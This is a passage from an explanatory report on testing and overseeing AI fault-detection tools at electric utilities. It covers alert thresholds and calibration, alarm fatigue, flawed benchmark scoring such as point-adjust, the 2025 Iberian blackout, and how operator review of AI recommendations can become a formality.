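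A classifier's output looks more like a probability, but it can be far too high. Because faults are rare, engineers often train classifiers on equal numbers of faulty and healthy examples, which makes the model greatly overestimate how likely a fault is. Suppose it gives a circuit a score of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. The odds of a fault were 1 to 1 in the training data but are 1 to 1,999 on the network. Bayes' rule therefore reduces the odds to 49 to 1,999, a probability of about 2.4%, which is only just high enough to justify a visit.

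Engineers can check calibration by sorting past cases that were kept out of training into bands by score and counting the failures in each band. If 1,000 circuits scored about 2%, roughly 20 should have failed, and chance alone would usually keep the count between 11 and 29. A count of 60 would mean that the tool understates the risk threefold. If it does so at every level, the company should inspect circuits that score about 0.7% or more, since the true risk at that score would be about 2%. Small samples are much less informative. Among 100 circuits with a true risk of 2%, there is a 13% chance that none will fail.

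Repairs can prevent failures that would otherwise be counted, as with CartoLine's outage percentage, so the company has to record the defects that crews find and estimate how many would have caused failures. It also needs to inspect a random sample of low-scoring circuits, as with low-priority incident reports.

### When crews are the limit

At the medium threshold, the tool flags about 34 circuits a day. If crews can visit only 20, the company has to choose among them, so ranking matters more than the threshold. It should rank circuits by probability times avoidable loss. A circuit with a 3% risk of a €40,000 loss (€1,200 on average) should come before one with a 10% risk of a €5,000 loss (€500).

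If losses are about equal, the scores only have to rank the circuits correctly, which an uncalibrated tool may do well. The threshold still matters on quiet days, when it stops crews from making visits just because they have time.

The figures also show what extra staff would be worth. If the additional alerts between the high and medium thresholds are equally likely to be real, the 21st visit has nearly a 5% chance of finding a fault and avoids about €950 on average. Overtime is worthwhile if the visit costs less than that.

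Sometimes a company cannot hire enough analysts to check every alert. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that checking every false alarm on individual data packets would take more than 37,000 analysts per shift, even with optimistic false-alarm rates and 2011 traffic volumes. A company in that position has to reduce the number of alerts before they reach analysts.

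### Ways to reduce the number of alerts

| Method | How it reduces alerts | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping | Combines alerts that probably have one cause | Can hide a second, unrelated fault |
| Persistence | Waits until a condition lasts or recurs | Delays every alert and misses brief incidents |
| Separate thresholds by equipment | Sets stricter limits where harmless deviations are common | Misses more faults on that equipment, and needs enough past failures of each type |
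| Second confirming signal | Requires another source to agree | Misses faults that only one source detects, and may have to wait for the slower source |

Suppose the company acts only when the tool flags a circuit on two consecutive days. If the results on the two days were independent, recall would fall to 81% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, leaving about four real alerts and one false alert a day. But healthy circuits often give odd readings for a lasting reason, such as a factory with large motors. If half of the false alerts recur the next day, about 50 false alerts a day remain and precision is 7.5%. Either way, staff learn of each fault at least a day later, and some circuits will fail in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also proposes waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

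A second signal helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. A second reading from the same faulty meter would not give this benefit. If the second signal confirms 80% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones, 3.6 real alerts and 5 false ones remain each day, for a precision of 42%, but the company misses almost one more fault a day.

Utilities can often remove many alarms by correcting a few sources. *Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) examined alarm logs from the distribution control centre of OG&E, an Oklahoma utility. Voltage regulators, which adjust the voltage along a line, produced 92.9% of the alarms logged in January 2023. These alarms switched on and off too quickly to appear on operators' screens, so the short delay OG&E plans will shorten the log without reducing operators' workload.

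The same team found a way to reduce the workload from alarms sent by reclosers, which are switches that open when a fault occurs and then try to restore power. Engineers and senior operators reviewed 57 signals from one type of recloser and 45 from another, and judged that only 9 required action. Sending the other signals to a secondary screen would have moved between 60% and 99% of each type's alarms there in every month from January to May 2023. Hemmati and colleagues do not report whether any of those alarms had preceded an incident, which OG&E would need to know before relying on the change.

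Events can be just as concentrated at a few sites. *Network Event & Alarm Transparency (NEAT)* (Begg, 2023) describes a three-month trial at National Grid Electricity Distribution in Britain, where three sites accounted for nearly 75% of the events that the analysis tool identified, most of them bursts of alarms. However, the trial had only 37 events.

Evidence on separate thresholds comes from health care. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 participants who used default alarm limits with 15 who used limits adjusted to each patient's condition. The group with adjusted limits had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

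### Published limits on alarm rates

The best-known limits come from industries such as chemicals and oil refining. They appear in ISA-18.2, a US standard, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises them for each operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
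| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

At the average alarm rate, an operator has about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the effect. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

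The summary uses older editions of the documents, so a company should check its targets against the newer ones. IEC (2022) has since published a second edition of its standard, and PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports a fourth edition of EEMUA 191. The Safety Centre also advises other industries to adapt the limits to their own conditions.

*Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) applies the limits to an electricity control room, treating 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage. One switching desk at the US utility FirstEnergy averaged 786 a day and was in alarm flood 26.3% of the time. The true average may be higher, because the paper's total for the same 181 days works out at 1,522 a day. The lower figure may leave out messages that a condition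 had returned to normal, which made up almost half of the alarms.

Bhatt and colleagues reserve the word "alarm" for conditions that need a response within 30 minutes. A cable that may fail next week does not, so its alert belongs in a maintenance queue. The 104 daily alerts in the example would take more than 17 hours to handle at ten minutes each. If they were treated as alarms, they would also use more than two-thirds of a 150-alarm allowance, before counting the control room's existing alarms.

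### How false alerts affect people's responses

People who receive many false alerts may respond more slowly or stop responding, an effect known as alarm fatigue. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested part of this effect with 51 volunteers at a US university. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms about accounts used from two distant cities within a short time. In one group, half of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were.

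| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. The base rate, rather than worse judgement, explains most of the difference in the second row. If the second group had had the same error rates as the first, only about 40% of the alarms it escalated would have been real. The extra time is the more convincing effect. But the task lasted less than an hour, so it could not show how months of false alarms affect people.

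Evidence from real work comes mostly from hospitals. For the 2015 study *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital and measured how quickly they responded to potentially critical alarms. As the number of alarms needing no action in the previous two hours rose from under 30 to 80 or more, the estimated response time rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on an ordinary ward.

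The sample was too small to adjust for workload, so part of the delay may be due to nurses being busier. Later observations of nurses found no link between response time and alarms in the previous two hours, although responses slowed as the shift went on. Research on drivers is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings and others in which they made little difference.

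The evidence does not establish what share of false alarms makes operators lose faith in a detector, so a company has to observe how its own staff respond. Axelsson assumed that most operators would have lost faith by the time half of the alarms were false.

### Signs of a badly set threshold

Unanswered alerts are the easiest sign to measure. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses also left 67% of monitor alarms unanswered, often because the patient needed nothing further. Investigating a random sample of unanswered alerts would show whether staff are skipping harmless ones or missing real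 faults.

Bulk dismissals show up in the log as many alerts closed at once, for example 40 within a minute. Staff may have good reason to dismiss a whole class of alerts if they know of a harmless local cause, but they will then also dismiss a real fault that produces the same alert. If the cause is well understood, engineers should build it into the tool. A log with almost no dismissals is also worth checking, since it may reflect automation bias.

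Customers will always report some incidents first, such as a tree falling on a line. If they are also the first to report many faults that develop slowly, the company should look up how the tool scored those circuits in the days before. An alert that nobody opened suggests that staff are receiving too many alerts. If the scores were just below the threshold, the threshold may be too high. If they were no higher than those of healthy circuits, changing the threshold will not help, because the tool cannot detect that kind of fault.

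## Testing a tool before it influences operations

To set a threshold, a company has to know its tool's recall and false-positive rate. Vendors can quote both, but their figures come from other companies' equipment, so the company needs to run its own tests whether or not the law requires them.

Suppose a company has 400 large transformers in its substations, and 30 of them developed serious internal faults over the past ten years. A new tool scores each transformer daily from its load, its temperature and the gases dissolved in its insulating oil, which build up when something inside overheats. The company already raises an alert when the temperature or a gas level passes a fixed limit, and it wants to know whether the tool would do better than this rule.

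### Seven stages

| Stage | Criterion for moving on |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Define the decision | A named person has agreed to act on the alerts, and the company has written down the recall, warning time and number of false alerts it requires |
| 2. List past incidents | Two engineers working separately agree on nearly every entry, and each entry rests on evidence other than an old alert |
| 3. Split the data by time | The tool meets the required figures in years later than any used to train or tune it |
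| 4. Compare with existing rules | The tool finds more faults than the rules do for the same number of alerts |
| 5. Replay past events | Alerts still come early enough when the tool receives the data as they originally arrived |
| 6. Run in shadow mode | False alerts on live data stay within the limit for a full year, and engineers can explain every missed fault |
| 7. Release to a limited area | Staff act on the alerts in time, and the tool misses no fault that the old rules would have caught |

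The decision comes first because it determines which alerts count as correct. In the example, a maintenance planner agrees to order an oil sample within three days of an alert. If the laboratory needs ten days and the repair crew another ten to arrange an outage, the test should count an alert that comes less than 23 days before a failure as a miss. If the laboratory can take four extra samples a week, the tool may raise only one alert for every 700 daily scores. The company should fix these figures before anyone sees a result, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the tool already meets.

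Repair records, laboratory reports and relay operations are better sources for the list of incidents than the alert log. Each entry needs the date the fault was found and an estimate of when it began, since the warning time depends on both.

Splitting by time means training on earlier years and testing on later ones. With so few faults, the company can train on the first three years and test on the fourth, then train on the first four and test on the fifth, and so on. If faults occur evenly, 21 of the 30 faults serve as test cases. A split by time also shows how well the tool performs when conditions change. In the area run by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020 because of pandemic restrictions. A random split would have put some of those weeks into the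 training data, so the test would not have shown how the tool performs on a change it was not trained on.

Testers must compare the new tool with existing rules at an equal number of alerts. Suppose the old rule finds 12 of the 21 faults with one alert a week, and the new tool finds 17 with four. If engineers lower the old rule's limits until it also raises four alerts a week, it may find 16. The new tool would then find only one more fault in seven years, which may not justify its cost.

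A replay checks the timing, so it has to supply each reading at the time it actually reached the company, gaps included. Archives usually hold cleaned data, with errors corrected and late readings in their proper places, but a gas reading may originally have arrived two days late or not at all.

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data, and the company records its output but does not use it for decisions. Three months in spring would not be enough, because transformers are under most stress in hot weather and at peak load. Even a full year is too short to estimate recall well. If faults average three a year, there is a 5% chance of seeing none, and the most likely counts are two and three. Shadow mode is much better for measuring false alerts and finding broken data connections. The company should also decide beforehand what to do if the tool gives a strong warning of a dangerous fault.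 An engineer outside the shift team can review such cases and call the control room, as long as the tool's output has already been recorded.

A limited release might cover one region while the old rules keep running everywhere. It is the first test of whether the planner actually orders the oil sample within three days. Staff should also practise switching the tool off. Checks are still needed after this stage because a tool can get worse after release.

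### PJM's trials

PJM's experiments show how a project can fail for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) draw four lessons from them in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is two years old, and PJM may use the technology differently today.

One lesson is to define the decision a tool will support before training a model. After a trader defaulted in a market where companies hedge against the cost of grid congestion, PJM tried using anomaly detection to monitor bids. The detector found unusual bids, but these were not necessarily harmful, and PJM had no procedure for responding to them. It also had no dedicated staff to watch the dashboards, and changes in the market data kept breaking them. In another trial, a detector showed anomalies in electricity demand moving across the map with a storm. This did not help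 operators decide what to do, and PJM dropped the project. In both cases, writing down the decision first would have shown that detecting anomalies was not enough to guide action.

PJM also learned not to depend on volunteers. Its machine learning team consisted of employees with other jobs, and some projects dragged on for years. One model, which forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids, did exceptionally well in some tests. The team planned to put it into use, but PJM ended the project because nobody had time to evaluate and maintain the model.

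The third lesson is that AI does not remove the need for human judgement. PJM tested software that searched outage tickets for cases where a transmission company was about to energise new equipment. Each company's tickets needed different preparation, which made the process too complex for daily use, so PJM left the task to people. A method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency passed its tests, but an internal discussion suggested that operators would still have to verify each plan.

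Walter and colleagues suggest starting with small tools that save staff time, such as a chatbot that searches PJM's manuals and market rules. PJM tested the chatbot for several months and judged it imperfect but promising.

### How a test can overstate performance

A random split can leak information from the future into training, and so can fields that staff fill in later. A transformer fault that develops over six weeks leaves 42 daily records. If engineers assign records at random, with 80% for training, about 34 of the 42 go into the training set and 8 into the test set. To do well on those 8, the tool only has to recognise a transformer whose failure is already in its training data. Splitting the records by time prevents this, but later data can still influence the result if engineers scale the readings by averages over all ten years or choose the threshold that works best in the test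 years.

A fair test uses data that played no part in designing the tool. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) used 48 recordings to make design choices, then fixed the design and scored it once on 350 others.

Labels that come from the old alarm system cause a different problem. Suppose the company builds its incident list from the alert log, so the list contains the 12 faults that the old rule caught and omits the 9 it missed. If the new tool finds 10 of the 12 and 7 of the 9, a test against this list will count those 7 as false alarms.

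| | Old rule | New tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall according to the alert log | 12 of 12 (100%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| True recall | 12 of 21 (57%) | 17 of 21 (81%) |

The test ranks the two in the wrong order. It also counts the 7 extra incidents the new tool found as false alerts. A model trained on these labels would learn to imitate the old rule and miss the same incidents.

The third problem is how detectors are scored on public benchmarks, which are collections of recordings with the anomalous stretches marked. Many studies use a method called point-adjust, which counts every reading in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The reasoning is that one alert is enough for staff to act. But a detector that flags one reading by chance gets full credit for a long event, while each false alert counts as only one wrong reading.

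For example, suppose a recording has 20,000 readings, and one anomaly covers 1,000 of them. A program that ignores the data and flags one reading in 200 at random will flag about 95 normal readings and 5 anomalous ones. The chance that it flags nothing in the anomaly is under 1%. Because at least one reading in the anomaly was flagged, point-adjust counts all 1,000 as detected, so recall is 100% and precision is 1,000 / 1,095, or 91%. The F1 score is 0.95, compared with about 0.01 without the adjustment.

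*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens on real benchmarks by comparing random scores with seven published methods on five datasets.

| Data source | Best published method, adjusted F1 | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Random scores, unadjusted F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small water treatment plant | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.216 |
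| Small water distribution system | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| NASA Mars mission | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.190 |
| NASA soil moisture satellite | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.227 |
| Computer servers | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.080 |

Random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. They did worse on the server data, where anomalies are rarer and last only 90 readings on average, so random scores are less likely to detect one by chance. The figures in the last column are almost exactly what a program would get by flagging every reading.

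The published methods also did poorly against simple alternatives. Kim and colleagues tried using the size of the input readings as the anomaly score, and also tried an untrained neural network. Without the adjustment, only one of the seven methods, GDN, beat both on more than one dataset. A utility can run the same check on any product it considers, since neither alternative requires training.

### What has replaced point-adjust

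Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version that credits the whole event only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of its readings. A more common choice now is VUS-PR, the volume under the precision-recall surface. It averages precision over all levels of recall, so nobody has to pick a threshold. It also gives partial credit for alerts just before or after an event, and averages the result over a range of time tolerances. *The Elephant in the Room*, by Liu and Paparrizos, presents the TSB-AD benchmark of 1,070 checked recordings, which uses VUS-PR as its main measure.

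Scores are much lower under this measure. *LEAP* (2026) collects published results on TSB-AD's multi-sensor recordings. The best deep forecasting model scores 0.41, and the best method from another family scores 0.48. Kim and colleagues used different data, so the change in scoring does not explain the whole drop from above 0.9. Still, a vendor that quotes an F1 of 0.95 on a public benchmark should have to say whether it used point-adjust.

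Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores can also do well under the replacement measures. Random scores counted as successful on a recording if they reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. In a single run, they succeeded on 2% of the 250 recordings under VUS-PR and on 11% under affiliation F1, which is based on the distance in time between alerts and events. When Lyu kept only the best of 41 random attempts, the shares rose to 8% and 98%. Under VUS-ROC, which is similar to VUS-PR but uses the false-positive rate instead of precision, the share rose from 4% to 60%. The study is a preprint by one researcher, but buyers can easily follow its advice to ask how many runs a vendor made before choosing the one it reports.

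VUS-PR scores can also be too high. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that random scores average 0.03 with no time tolerance but 0.16 when the tolerance extends to 128 readings. Their proposed correction, which adjusts the tolerance for each event and allows for chance, reduces the 0.16 to 0.04.

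No single measure of anomaly detection performance suits every purpose. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, checked 37 measures against nine requirements, such as preferring early alerts and penalising repeated ones. None met all nine, and they then proposed two new measures that do. In one of their examples, many measures give the same score to a prompt, continuous alert and a late one that keeps switching on and off, provided both cover the same number of anomalous readings. The second alert would annoy operators and leave them less time to respond.

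*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which combines recall measured by event with precision measured by reading, where one warning during an event is enough. A utility testing its own tool can use more direct measures, counting the faults for which an alert came in time, the separate false alerts per week, and the days of warning. Staff can compare these results with the requirements they wrote down at the first stage.

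### How much a few incidents can prove

Suppose the tool catches every fault in the test. If its true miss rate is m and the faults are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Faults tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
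| --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples. The company could test on all 30 faults only if the vendor had trained the tool entirely on other data, and even if the tool caught all 30, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 faults without a miss, which would take about 100 years to collect at three faults a year. With one miss in 30, the true rate could be as high as 15%, and the company would need about 470 faults with only one miss to show that it is below 1%.

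The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent and resemble future ones. If 12 of the 30 transformers came from one batch with the same design flaw, their faults provide much less evidence than 12 unrelated faults would. The evidence for each type of fault is weaker still. If only three of the faults were in the tap changer, the part that adjusts the voltage, catching all three is consistent with missing up to 63% of such faults.

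Twenty similar companies could collect 300 faults in about five years by pooling their records, although differences in equipment and maintenance would make the result less certain for any one of them. False alerts are far easier to measure, because scoring 400 transformers every day produces 146,000 scores a year.

Simulated faults can provide some of the missing evidence. Engineers can add the signature of a known fault to real recordings from healthy transformers, then vary its size, speed and timing. This shows the smallest fault the tool can detect and how much warning it gives. It can also reveal software mistakes, such as an alert that never reaches the planner. But 300 variations of one simulated fault are not 300 independent incidents, so the company should report them separately from real faults and not use them to claim a miss rate below 1%. The company can also simulate the real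 faults on its list and check whether the tool scores the copies and the originals alike. If the copies are easier to detect, the other simulated results are probably too optimistic.

### A blackout with no precedent

Some failures are missing from the records because they have never happened before. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls this the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

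Grid voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

According to ENTSO-E, the voltage began to vary significantly at 10:30. Around midday, the French and Spanish operators damped oscillations on the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage, which stayed within its operating range. Spanish operators had disconnected shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. They had to reconnect them by hand, which took time, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The collapse then took less than half a minute.

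| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Generators in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage higher and caused others to disconnect. Many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output and did not adjust it in response to the voltage. Automatic defence plans disconnected customers, which helps when generation is short but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage.

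A list of European blackouts compiled before that day would not have contained a cascade of this kind, so a supervised classifier would have had no example to learn from, and no replay could have measured its recall on such cascades. ENTSO-E's findings do not establish whether a learned detector would have given operators a useful warning.

Simulating such a cascade beforehand would have required accurate data about the equipment. ENTSO-E found that the protection settings of many generators departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A simulation using the official settings could therefore have shown generators staying connected at voltages where the real ones tripped. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that investigators also struggled to get good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies after the blackout,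 and that some was still missing when they published their factual report in October 2025.

Engineers can now add the blackout to their test sets, along with one in North Macedonia. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had also attributed that blackout to overvoltage. Two cases are far too few to estimate a miss rate. A company's test results should therefore list the types of failure for which it had no cases, so that nobody removes an existing protection because of a test that didn't cover the failures it guards against.

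### SAFERai.power

Utilities have so far had to devise most of these tests themselves. On 6 August 2026, EPRI announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to give them a common method for judging whether an AI system is ready for use. The American Public Power Association lists 28 founding members, including utilities such as Duke Energy, Southern California Edison and the Tennessee Valley Authority; the grid operators PJM and MISO; Microsoft and NVIDIA; and NERC. T&D World reports that the president of the association of US state utility regulators also supports it.

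The members plan to produce a risk framework, evidence packages and an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework will set out failure scenarios, safeguards and levels of autonomy, with stricter safeguards for systems that can act on equipment. The evidence packages will provide templates for a "risk file" on each system, covering its purpose, data, limitations, test results and the events that should trigger a new assessment. The toolkit will help staff collect this evidence and draft the documents, but people will keep the authority to decide.

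EPRI's *SAFERai* page separates the vendor's evidence about a product from the utility's evidence about its own installation. This division is sensible because a product that passed the vendor's tests can still be unsafe if a utility gives it the wrong permissions or connects it to poor data. However, the division does not solve the shortage of incidents unless members also agree to share fault records.

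EPRI's page offered no finished framework, template or tool on 7 August 2026, the day after the announcement. The roadmap schedules test protocols for months 7 to 12, version 1.0 of the framework for months 13 to 18, and the full toolkit for 2028. Founding members get access before the public release. They pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year for two years and contribute about 80 hours of expert time.

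A utility that cannot wait can already use COGNITO, a self-assessment framework for grid operators of all sizes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* sets out five steps, from finding possible uses for AI to choosing safeguards. A company can stop after the first phase, which examines the opportunities and the consequences of failure. The laboratory also offers an online version, *Welcome to COGNITO*. The framework can help with the first of the seven stages, but the company still has to measure the tool's recall and false alerts on its own data.

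## Human review of alerts and recommendations

A tool that passes its tests will still make mistakes, and most companies rely on a person to catch them. A control room operator reads the alert or recommendation, compares it with other evidence, and accepts or rejects it. This review helps only if the operator has information the tool lacks, time to use it, and the authority to overrule the tool.

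Suppose a tool recommends opening a breaker to relieve an overloaded line. The operator knows from a phone call that a crew is about to disconnect the neighbouring line, which would have to carry the extra power. The tool has no record of the call, so only the operator can stop the mistake. If the operator clicks "accept" after three seconds, the company will have a record of human approval even though nobody reviewed the recommendation.

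### How operators lose their independence

NERC warns of several ways human review can fail in a control room. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Another is habitual approval, which even careful operators can develop. After 200 sound recommendations, checking the next one feels like wasted effort, and the operator may approve it before reading it.

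Operators may also trust one source over contrary signals. An operator who believes a main display showing normal conditions will look for reasons to discount calls from neighbouring companies reporting low voltages. Operators in Ohio did this in 2003, when their alarm software had stopped without warning.

NERC is also concerned that operators may lose track of the grid's state. Operators who only approve finished switching plans may not know which lines are close to their limits, as they would if they had worked out the plans themselves. If the tool then fails, they have to rebuild that knowledge during an emergency.

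NERC warns that when a tool saves operators time, new duties may fill the time they could have used for checking. If software cuts the analysis of an overload from 20 minutes to 5 and the company then gives the operator a second region to watch, the operator has no more time to check and knows each region less well. The demands on operators are already growing. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, attribute more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins to the variable output of renewable energy.

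NERC holds that the operator should make the final decision, but operators can also err by rejecting good advice. *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) calls this algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm might perform better.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a tool sorts 10,000 cases into incidents and normal conditions and is right 97% of the time. Reviewers check every case. They catch 60% of the tool's errors but wrongly overrule 5% of its correct outputs.

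| | Without review | With review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool errors that remain | 300 | 120 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 0 | 485 |
| Total errors | 300 (3%) | 605 (about 6%) |

The reviewers correct 180 of the tool's 300 errors but introduce 485 new ones by overruling correct outputs. Even if they caught all 300, the total would still rise from 300 to 485. Reviewers can easily add more errors than they remove because the tool produces about 32 correct outputs for every wrong one. At a 60% catch rate, review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly overrule fewer than about 1.9% of the correct outputs.

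This count treats a missed incident and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose that 200 of the cases are real incidents, and that the tool's 300 errors are 60 missed incidents and 240 false alarms. Suppose also that a missed incident costs €20,000 and a false alarm €400, as in the earlier example of circuit inspections, and that the reviewers' error rates are the same for every type of case.

| | No review | Review of every case | Review of alerts only |
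| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 10,000 | 380 |
| Missed incidents | 60 | 31 | 67 |
| False alarms | 240 | 574 | 96 |
| Error rate | 3.0% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Cost of errors | €1,296,000 | €849,600 | €1,378,400 |

Reviewing every case doubles the error rate but saves about €446,000, because the reviewers find 36 of the incidents the tool missed and dismiss only 7 that it had found. Review is worthwhile if it costs less than about €44 a case.

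Reviewing only the alerts nearly halves the error rate but raises the total cost of the errors, even before the company pays the reviewers. The reviewers remove 144 false alarms, which saves €57,600, but dismiss 7 real incidents, which costs €140,000. They also cannot find the 60 incidents for which the tool raised no alert. With these figures, the company should require a second opinion before anyone dismisses an alert, and have the reviewers check some of the cases that the tool marked as normal.

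### Signs that review has become a formality

Reviewers should approve most outputs of a good tool, but a long run of approvals is a reason to suspect that they have missed errors. If a tool is wrong 3% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 outputs in a row are all correct is about 5%. A reviewer who approves 100 in a row has therefore probably accepted at least one mistake, and one who approves 500 in a row almost certainly has.

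Response times give more direct evidence of whether operators review recommendations. If reading the line loadings and the substation diagram takes two minutes and most approvals take ten seconds, the operator is not reading both before most approvals. The software can also record which displays the operator opened. Supervisors can occasionally ask an operator, just after an approval, what would have led to a refusal. An operator who can't name anything has probably not reviewed the recommendation.

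The company should also monitor how operators respond when alerts become more frequent. If they spend half as long on each alert but approve the same share, they may have stopped checking the difficult cases.

### Experiments with grid operators

There is little experimental evidence from working grid operators. One of the closest studies comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the transmission operator TenneT. GridOptions predicts line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes several switching plans to prevent them.

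The tool's eight users, all senior operators, took part one at a time. Each worked through 11 small tasks, and the researchers recorded whether the operator completed each one alone, with help or not at all. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. The average success score was 90 out of 100, while the score for trust in AI tools was only 69. Three of the operators then did less structured tasks. They gave the tool a usability score of 92 and a workload score of zero.

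These results show that the operators can use the tool, but not that they would reject a bad plan. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no situation in which the AI gave poorer advice. They also chose two of the three operators in the second round for their excellent results in the first. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks put the operators under little pressure, so the test can't show how they would check plans during a storm.

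The operators sometimes skipped the last steps, which involved opening the substation diagram to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew those actions. This may do no harm when an operator is experienced, but the operator would miss an error that appears only in the diagram.

The AI4REALNET project has planned broader tests. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, these include 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, simulated cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for measuring trust and workload.

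Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has developed a method that measures both operators' opinions and the quality of their decisions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to contingency analysis, in which operators work out what would happen if the grid lost any single piece of equipment. A neural network recommended ways to prevent the resulting problems. The researchers measured how long operators took, how many changes they made to the grid, and how far the grid remained outside its limits afterwards. They also recorded heart rate variability, which falls as mental effort rises.

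Measuring remaining violations is especially useful because an operator may trust a tool and work quickly but still leave a line overloaded. The pilot had one participant, so it demonstrates the method but is not evidence about operators in general.

A utility that uses these measures will also need a comparison group. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) provides a design to follow, though it studied a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group handled alarms with a panel of written procedures, and the other had the same panel plus a box of AI suggestions. Because the groups' screens were otherwise identical, researchers can more confidently attribute a difference in performance to the suggestions.

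Fallon and colleagues cite stronger evidence of harm, from another process-control simulation that Wickens and colleagues described in 2015. In it, automation bias made participants worse at diagnosing faults in the automation and increased their workload. Process plants and grid control rooms have similar alarms and procedures, so utilities can reasonably treat this result as a warning. The size of the effect may differ in grid control rooms, because operators there work in teams and coordinate with neighbouring companies.

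### Do explanations improve decisions?

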